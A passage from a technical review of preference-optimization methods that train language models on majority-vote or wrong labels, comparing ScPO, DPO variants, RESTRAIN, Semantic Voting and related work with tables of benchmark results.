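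A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some chosen responses for ARC-Challenge presumably reached the right letter through bad reasoning, but training still helped. Pang and colleagues caution that nearly all their training text came from the model itself, and that the supervised term may not be necessary for text from other models.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

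ScPO starts from problems without answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer. ScPO discards the problem if the most common answer has fewer than four votes. Otherwise, the chosen response is a random solution that reaches the most common answer, and the rejected response is one that reaches the least common answer. Sometimes all eight solutions agree, leaving none to reject, so the model also writes eight more at a higher sampling temperature to make its answers more varied.

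Llama 3 8B Instruct adds new problems in the style of the existing ones. Some have no solution, but these should rarely produce a clear majority, so the vote should filter them out. After training, the improved model repeats the process once with a stricter threshold.

All of this assumes that a model's mistakes are mostly random, so that wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same answer.

Let $V(y)$ be the number of votes for the final answer in response $y$, and $k$ the number of samples. Each pair has the weight

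$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = w(x)\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is DPO+NLL. The weight multiplies both of its terms, so the model imitates a doubtful chosen response less. A vote of 7 to 1 gives a weight of $(7-1)/8 = 0.75$. If the chosen answer has 3 votes and the rejected one has 2, the weight is $(3-2)/8 = 0.125$, and the supervised term is one sixth as strong as in the 7 to 1 case.

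| Votes | Chosen answer's share | Weight | Passes the four-vote threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–1 | 88% | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5–3 | 63% | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4–3–1 | 50% | 0.375 | Yes |
| 3–3–2 | 38% | 0.125 | No |

In the middle rows, the chosen answer has more support in the 5–3 vote than in the 4–3–1 vote, but the model imitates it less because the weight measures its lead over the rejected answer. That lead is a sensible way to scale a comparison, but the chosen answer's own share of the vote would be a better weight for the supervised term.

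The weight also leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged, so a doubtful pair moves the model less but in the same direction. With ScPO's settings ($\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$) and a solution of 100 tokens, the contrastive term starts out 25 times as strong as the supervised term. The two become equal once the chosen response's log-probability lead over the rejected one has grown by about 8. ScPO makes up to ten passes through the data, so the supervised term is probably stronger for much of the training, whatever the weight.

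### Results with and without gold answers

The table gives accuracy after two rounds of training, starting from Llama 3 8B. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must fill in a whole grid correctly. The puzzles have no public solutions, so nobody could train on gold answers.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| DPO+NLL, pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 (one round) |
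| SFT on majority answers | 56.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| DPO+NLL with gold answers | 64.3 | 20.3 | – |
| ScPO, with gold answers where available | 66.6 | 20.5 | – |

Without any gold answers, ScPO scored within a point of training that used them. It had the advantage of extra generated problems, but the first round on GSM8K used none of these, and the scores were just as close (61.0 against 61.4).

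*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* has no ablation of the supervised term, so it doesn't show how much that term adds to ScPO. The nearest baseline is SFT, which drops the contrastive term and the weights. ScPO scores 7.2 points higher than SFT on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH. Imitating majority answers helped by itself in these runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, SFT barely changed the MATH score (15.7 before and 15.9 after), while ScPO raised it to 23.2.

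With every weight set to 1, accuracy was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 lower on MATH in the first round, and 1.3 and 1.0 lower in the second. But when the second-round model answered MATH problems by a vote of eight samples, it scored 25.6 without the weights and 24.6 with them, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that weighting wins in all cases. The test also changed the weight on the supervised and contrastive terms together, so the benefit may have come from the contrastive term alone.

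The vote threshold had a larger effect on data quality, measured by how much more accurate the chosen responses were than the rejected ones according to MATH's answer key.

| Share of votes required | Chosen accuracy minus rejected accuracy | Training pairs | MATH score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4 |
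| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8 |

A stricter threshold gives better labels but fewer of them, and 700 pairs were apparently too few. The second column also gives an upper bound on the share of chosen responses that are wrong. At the usual threshold of 50%, at least 57% are right, so at most 43% are wrong. At 10%, which every problem passes, up to 82% could be wrong. The true share at 10% is probably close to that bound, because the untrained model's majority vote solves only 18.2% of the MATH test problems.

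Yet training on those mostly wrong responses raised the score by a point. The weights helped limit the damage, since a problem with eight different answers has a weight of zero, and a vote of two against one has a weight of only 0.125. The starting model also had no instruction training, so it could learn how to set out an answer even from wrong solutions.

### Errors that the vote can't expose

Weighting by votes fails when the model is consistently wrong. If seven of eight samples answer 15 to the roommates question from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, and the eighth gives the correct 25, the mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.75. The supervised term then trains the model to imitate the wrong solution at nearly full weight.

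*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. A model that usually gets a question right may draw an unlucky set of samples, or the model may usually get the question wrong. Drawing more samples makes a wrong vote less likely in the first case but more likely in the second. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The majority vote is then wrong 60% of the time with one sample, 73% with nine and about 98% with 101. The votes alone can't distinguish a popular wrong answer from a popular right one.

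Weighting helps more when accuracy rises steeply with agreement. For example, half the pairs might have a weight of 0.75 and the other half 0.25. If 10% of the high-weight chosen responses and 60% of the low-weight ones are wrong, weighting cuts the wrong responses' share of the supervised term from 35% to 22.5%. If the error rates are 50% and 70%, it cuts that share only from 60% to 55%.

On GSM8K, agreement among answers is a good guide to correctness. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between votes and accuracy on that dataset, compared with 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. The high figure for ZebraLogic makes sense because each answer is an entire grid, and two wrong grids rarely match.

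Multiple-choice questions are at the other extreme, since samples have only a few wrong options to agree on. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's most common answer was more accurate where its samples agreed least, so weighting by agreement would have increased the share of imitation going to wrong answers. The high-agreement groups are small, with 43 questions for Qwen and 21 for Llama among the 151 that Bahuguna reserved for confirming the result.

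Token probabilities were no better as a measure of confidence. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the log-probability of its option letter was typically at least 20 higher than the next option's. Among samples for the same question, this margin didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Both models are weak at GPQA, where their majority votes get only about a third of the questions right. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to filter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the factual errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples and in its most probable answer, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made as many of these consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. Weighting by confidence would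 therefore give full weight to a larger share of a larger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error. They measured how often it rated a random error as more suspicious than a random right answer, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. A second model might help more, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

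The majority answer can be wrong even when at least one sample is correct. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this for many problems in a large maths set, using 64 samples per problem from each of two models. Larger majorities were still more often right, which ScPO relies on. Under ScPO's pairing rule, a correct answer that appears in few samples is a likely candidate for the rejected response.

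### Repeated training on the model's own votes

Training on majority answers makes a model's answers more consistent, whether the majority is right or wrong. In ScPO, the vote share of the most common answers rose with each round. The second round improved the accuracy of single answers, but majority-vote accuracy fell from 71.5 to 71.1 on GSM8K and from 25.7 to 24.6 on MATH. A third round added less than a point to single-answer accuracy.

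Two rounds give errors little time to build up. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) takes new votes throughout training and rewards the model for giving the majority answer. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, its accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 50 steps.

RESTRAIN, the alternative from Yu and colleagues, treats every sampled answer as possibly right and weights it by its frequency. It penalizes all the samples when hardly any agree, and weights each problem by the size of its majority. It averaged 51.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for TTRL and 51.4 for training with gold answers. When Yu and colleagues used only the majority answer as the label but kept the penalty and the problem weighting, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5, slightly below the untrained model.

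The weight on each problem is the part of the method most similar to ScPO. Removing it lowered the average score by 3.3 points, but nearly all of the drop came from one science benchmark, and the average of the other five fell by only 0.5 points. Yu and colleagues compute the weights once, from the starting model, which worked better than updating them during training. Updated weights can rise as the model grows more confident in an error.

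A similar collapse occurred in experiments with DPO. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, where it initially solved 0.8% of the problems. The model's majority answers were almost always wrong, yet their share of the vote rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. All four methods they tried on this task collapsed, including their own version of DPO, which adjusts training on each problem according to the size of the majority.

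That version of DPO has a reference model and, for ordinary pairs, no supervised term. A model that keeps labelling its own output can evidently settle on wrong answers without being trained to imitate them. The reference model gave little protection because the method replaces it with the current model before every update, so nothing holds the model near its starting point.

When all the samples for a problem agree, the method stores them. It uses imitation only if a later vote favours another answer, training the model on the stored solutions with a supervised loss. Without this step, Llama-3.2-3B's score on 500 MATH problems fell from 58.4 to 56.3. The step helped on a task where the model was right fairly often, but it would also preserve a unanimous error.

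### Semantic Voting and plain DPO

An ordinary vote requires answers that match exactly, which rules out tasks such as translation. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares meanings instead. The model writes 64 responses, and a small embedding model turns each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Clustering then removes the outliers. Within the largest cluster, the response most similar to the others on average becomes the chosen response, and the least similar becomes the rejected one.

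Jiang and colleagues train on these pairs with plain DPO, without a supervised term or weights, because they consider DPO robust to mislabelled pairs. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) for this, but that paper introduces rDPO, not plain DPO. Jiang and colleagues also don't compare DPO with SFT or DPO+NLL, so their experiments provide no evidence that leaving out the supervised term helped.

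The labels are noisy. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the voting scores and MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, was between 0.10 and 0.24. Ignoring ties, the two measures rank about 55% to 62% of pairs the same way. The training pairs come from the extremes of the ranking, so their labels are probably somewhat better.

Training on these labels still improved translation. Averaged over four languages into English, Qwen2.5-7B's BLEU score rose from 17.9 to 20.0, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 21.9 to 22.3. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the models were nearly always worse than before training. The labels therefore contained useful information, and DPO did little to prevent the harm from reversing all of them.

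Two other ways to build pairs from a model's own responses, asking the model to grade them and preferring those it was most certain of, sometimes gave larger gains than Semantic Voting but sometimes ruined the model. Semantic Voting had no such failures, but it made the output less varied. The spread of meanings among Qwen2.5-7B's translations fell by 13% to 21%.

If nearly all of a model's translations omit the same phrase, the omission mostly cancels out of the contrastive term, though a supervised term would reinforce it. ScPO differs because its chosen and rejected responses have different final answers by design, so both terms make a popular wrong answer more likely.

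## When both answers are wrong

In the majority-vote experiments, only some of the chosen responses were wrong, so the gains may have come from the correct ones. Yao and colleagues ruled this out by deleting every correct response before making their pairs. They trained mostly with DPO, but also tried ORPO and SimPO on one task.

### Degrees of wrongness

Checking the label on a pair of wrong answers requires a measure of how wrong each answer is. Yao and colleagues used a different measure for each of their four tasks. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better answer.

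- **Shortest path.** The model looks for the shortest route between two points in a network. An answer of length $w$ scores $1 - (w - w_{\text{best}})/(w_{\text{worst}} - w_{\text{best}})$, where $w_{\text{best}}$ is the shortest length and $w_{\text{worst}}$ is the length of the longest route that visits no point twice. If these are 5 and 15, a path of length 8 scores 0.7 and a path of length 11 scores 0.4.
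- **Knowledge Crosswords.** In these multiple-choice questions, each option fills three blanks in a set of linked facts. The score is the share of blanks that are right.
- **Biographies.** The score is the share of factual claims that passages from Wikipedia support. A biography counts as correct if it scores above 0.9.
- **COM².** These are multiple-choice questions about common sense. Another model, Vera, rates how plausible each option is.

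Most of these scores require an answer key, so Yao and colleagues tested whether language models could rank the answers instead. They got the best results by having GPT-4o grade five answers at a time from 0 to 5 and keeping only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in grade. This gave the 70.9% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 64.1% when they kept half of the pairs. Preferring the answer that came up more often in repeated samples gave about 56%, and preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than guessing.

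GPT-4o had trouble judging small differences. In the crosswords, it ranked two correct blanks above none 83% of the time, but one correct blank above none only 53% of the time. It was also poor at ranking its own wrong answers, with accuracy between 40% and 59% depending on the task. That is a problem for the method's intended use, because the hardest tasks have no stronger judge.

### DPO on wrong answers only

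Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs in each run. The answers came either from Llama alone or from Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o together. They combined each source of answers with four sets of labels, three from GPT-4o and one from the measures of wrongness, which made eight runs per task.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after: average (range) | Score of wrong answers before | Score of wrong answers after (average) |
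|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 22.5 (17.9–30.3) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5 | 58.7 (56.5–62.7) | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 8.0 (4.3–12.9) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| COM² | 66.9 | 68.3 (66.0–69.8) | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Accuracy rose in 30 of the 32 runs, with an average gain of 4.5 points across all 32, and the remaining errors became milder. DPO can therefore make a model answer correctly more often even when every chosen response is wrong.

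The size of the gain is less certain. The shortest-path test set has about 38 questions and the others about 62, so the 1.4-point gain on COM² could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues also searched over 81 combinations of training settings, using validation sets just as small. The two shortest-path runs that reached about 30% are the best of eight, so the average gain of 8 points is a fairer estimate.

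In every run, the labels came from GPT-4o or from the measures of wrongness, both probably more accurate than the student's own judgments. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can improve by ranking its own errors.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell by 0.044. Most of this drop seems to come from higher accuracy. On the shortest-path task, calibration error fell by 0.107 on average, while accuracy rose by 0.083. If the model is overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy accounts for 0.083 of that drop, and lower confidence accounts for the other 0.024. By the same reasoning, higher accuracy accounts for 0.053 of the 0.055 improvement on biographies.

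More accurate labels didn't reliably produce better students. On the shortest-path task, labels computed from the true path lengths gave 18.2% and 22.6%, while the pairs with the largest gaps in GPT-4o's grades gave 29.2% and 30.3%, even though those grades ranked only about two thirds of such pairs correctly. The larger quality gaps in these pairs may explain the difference, since larger gaps also helped the students trained on weak models' answers. It may also have helped that GPT-4o graded the reasoning, which path length doesn't measure. Across all the tasks, Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between label accuracy and gains in accuracy, although better labels clearly helped on biographies.

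The gains didn't extend far beyond the training tasks. Students trained on shortest paths made much milder errors on another network problem, finding the maximum flow between two points, but solved hardly any more of them. Yao and colleagues also trained on medical exam questions and university science problems, for which they had no measure of wrongness. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight runs on these tasks, mostly by a point or two. These tasks may be closer to real use than the main four, since people who lack correct answers will often lack a measure of wrongness too.

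### Adding correct answers

Yao and colleagues also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on half-and-half mixtures of the two kinds. They left out biographies, which have no single right answer.

| | Shortest path | Knowledge Crosswords | COM² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 |
| Wrong over wrong (best of eight runs) | 30.3 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| Right over wrong, Llama's answers | 15.3 | 80.5 | 69.2 |
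| Right over wrong, three models' answers | 26.8 | 78.7 | 71.1 |
| Half of each (best of eight runs) | 30.8 | 78.5 | 74.8 |

Taking the best of eight runs overstates the results in the second and last rows. Correct answers still clearly raised accuracy on the crosswords far more than wrong-over-wrong pairs did, by about 25 points compared with at most 7.

On the shortest-path task, right-over-wrong pairs made from Llama's own answers added only about a point. Llama solves about one in seven of these problems, so its correct answers presumably came from a small set of easier problems. Wrong answers are available for nearly every problem, including the hardest. Wrong-over-wrong pairs are therefore most useful where a model rarely succeeds, provided there is still a way to rank its wrong answers.

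### Wrong solutions to maths problems

Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations of right and wrong solutions on the same 3,500 maths problems. They used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on solutions written entirely by the 4-billion-parameter version. Training raised the larger model's average maths score from about 71.1 to 73.0 with right-over-wrong pairs and to 71.9 with wrong-over-wrong pairs, the smallest gain of the four.

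Wrong chosen responses did no visible harm here, but the student may not have learned to prefer better answers either. Pairs that preferred a wrong solution to a right one also raised the maths score, slightly more than the wrong-over-wrong pairs did. Lee and colleagues used only correctness to make the pairs, so the two solutions in a wrong-over-wrong pair were presumably in no particular order of quality. The 0.8-point gain from those pairs is therefore weak evidence for learning from degrees of wrongness. It may be due to chance, or to an effect of DPO training that doesn't depend on the labels.

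### ORPO and SimPO on the shortest-path pairs

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues repeat the shortest-path experiment with ORPO, SimPO, IPO and SPPO. SPPO uses a reference model, as IPO does, but pushes each response's score towards its own target. They tested each loss in six set-ups, one for each combination of GPT-4o's three sets of labels and the two sources of answers. SimPO collapsed in all six and IPO in four. ORPO and SPPO left the model worse than before training.

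Yao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of these losses on chosen responses that are all known to be wrong. At first sight, their results suggest that both reference-free losses are unsafe on such data. They conclude that the losses other than DPO are sensitive to noisy labels and can't be used on it without tuning.

However, the difference in tuning may explain much of the result. DPO was tuned over 81 settings, while the other four losses were not tuned. SimPO in particular is sensitive to the learning rate, as Meng and colleagues showed, and the rates in the DPO search differed by a factor of ten. The six set-ups also leave out the labels based on true path lengths, so they can't show whether noisy labels caused the failures.

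SimPO has no supervised term, so copying through one can't explain its collapse. The missing reference model doesn't fully explain it either, since IPO has a reference model and usually collapsed too. ORPO has a supervised term and avoided collapse, which fits the earlier translation results, where the term kept reference-free training stable.

ORPO's final drop in performance may have come from copying wrong paths, but a badly chosen learning rate could have the same effect. Sun and colleagues also used ORPO on pairs in which most of the final answers were wrong, and all their students improved. Separating these explanations would require tuning ORPO as carefully as DPO and counting how often the student reproduces the specific wrong paths it was trained on.

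### What a supervised term would probably do

Yao and colleagues didn't train DPO with a supervised term, so the term's effect on a chosen path of length 8 can only be predicted. By the same reasoning as in the three-answer example, the term would keep making that path more likely, partly at the expense of the correct path of length 5.

None of the chosen paths in the dataset is correct, so a student that imitated them perfectly would solve none of the training problems. But each chosen path is usually the better of two wrong ones, so imitating them could also make the student's errors milder. A strong supervised term should therefore raise the score for the remaining wrong answers but lead to lower accuracy than DPO alone, which improved both measures.

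Results from SFT on verified-wrong solutions give a reason to doubt the prediction about accuracy. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* showed that this training can make a model better at the same problems it has seen solved wrongly. Yu and colleagues also found that adding wrong solutions to a small set of right ones helped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five maths benchmarks after training on 512 right solutions, and 26.4% when five wrong solutions were added for each right one. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

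Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model averaged 50.3% when trained on only wrong solutions, 50.0% when trained on all solutions, and 53.5% when trained on only right ones.

How far this applies to shortest paths depends on how much of each response is worth imitating. The solutions that Yu and colleagues used averaged over 1,300 tokens, long enough to contain many correct steps. A wrong path can also contain useful steps, such as a correct first move or a correct sum of lengths. Even so, the supervised term would probably do more harm later in training, once the student has learned the answer format and has little left to imitate except the wrong path itself.

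### When a wrong answer is the goal

Sometimes people want a model to give wrong answers. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model to write the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. Their dataset had 1,434 questions for children aged 10 to 13, each with three wrong options and a teacher's description of the error behind each option.

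The model receives a question and an error, and must give the answer that a pupil making that error would give. In one example, the question asks for 130% of 40, which is 52, but the pupil finds 13% instead. The desired answer is therefore 5.2, but a model trained by SFT alone gave 12. Parikh and colleagues also trained models on the reverse task, describing the error behind a given wrong option.

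In each DPO pair, the preferred response is the teacher's wrong option for the stated error. In one version, the rejected responses are the teachers' other wrong options for the same question, so both answers are always mathematically wrong. In the other version, the rejected responses are the model's own outputs that don't match the teacher's. The table gives the percentage of wrong options that matched the teacher's exactly and the percentage of error descriptions that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent.

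| Training | Wrong options: teachers' rejected | Wrong options: model's rejected | Error descriptions: teachers' rejected | Error descriptions: model's rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.8 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.7 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| SFT, then DPO with supervised term | 49.1 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 49.7 |
| SFT, then DPO and SFT in alternate epochs | 51.4 | 51.6 | 57.0 | 56.6 |

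DPO improved on SFT in every column. Adding a supervised term to its loss gained about a point and a half on wrong options, but made little difference or slightly hurt results on error descriptions. Alternating between DPO and SFT worked better than either. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the two objectives conflict when combined in one loss. The alternating runs may also have benefited from a different balance between imitation and comparison, an effect the table doesn't isolate.

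SFT alone produced the exact wrong answer less than half the time, so a wrong chosen response isn't necessarily easy to learn. The model has to apply the error to new numbers, which can be as hard as solving the problem correctly. But some outputs copied the training data directly. When asked to explain a wrong answer of 64, the model repeated a teacher's explanation from a similar training question, even though that explanation didn't fit 64.

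In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), the model plays a pupil who has already made a mistake. Suppose the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 82 − 25 = 63. A realistic pupil should correct this after a relevant explanation of borrowing. If the teacher only says the answer is wrong, or explains some other error, the pupil should usually stick to 63 or become confused.

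Do and colleagues score this as the share of pupils who switch to the correct answer after relevant feedback, minus the average share who switch after the two unhelpful kinds. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters scored between 0 and 0.14, because they switched about as often after each kind of feedback. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B gave the correct answer at least 92% of the time after all three kinds.

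SFT on about 7,000 examples written by GPT-4o-mini changed this. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on those problems by 0.56 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.45. On a second dataset with more finely divided errors, the gains were 0.25 and 0.09. The models still switched after relevant feedback, but much less often after unhelpful feedback.

DPO added little after SFT. In many of its pairs, the preferred reply kept the wrong answer and the rejected reply gave the right one, the reverse of an ordinary maths pair. Reinforcement learning that rewarded selective switching gave more consistent gains. But Do and colleagues always ran SFT first, which left less for DPO to improve, and the results don't show what DPO would have done alone.

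Training a capable model to imitate a few thousand examples was thus enough to make it keep an answer it could have corrected. The effect also appeared when Do and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so the model had learned more than particular errors. However, the prompt supplied the mistake, so the model didn't have to come up with it.

These chosen responses are mathematically wrong but right for the task, and the prompt makes clear that the model should produce or maintain an error. When a wrong chosen response answers an ordinary question, the prompt doesn't indicate that an error is wanted. Neither paper tests whether its models also became worse at ordinary maths questions.
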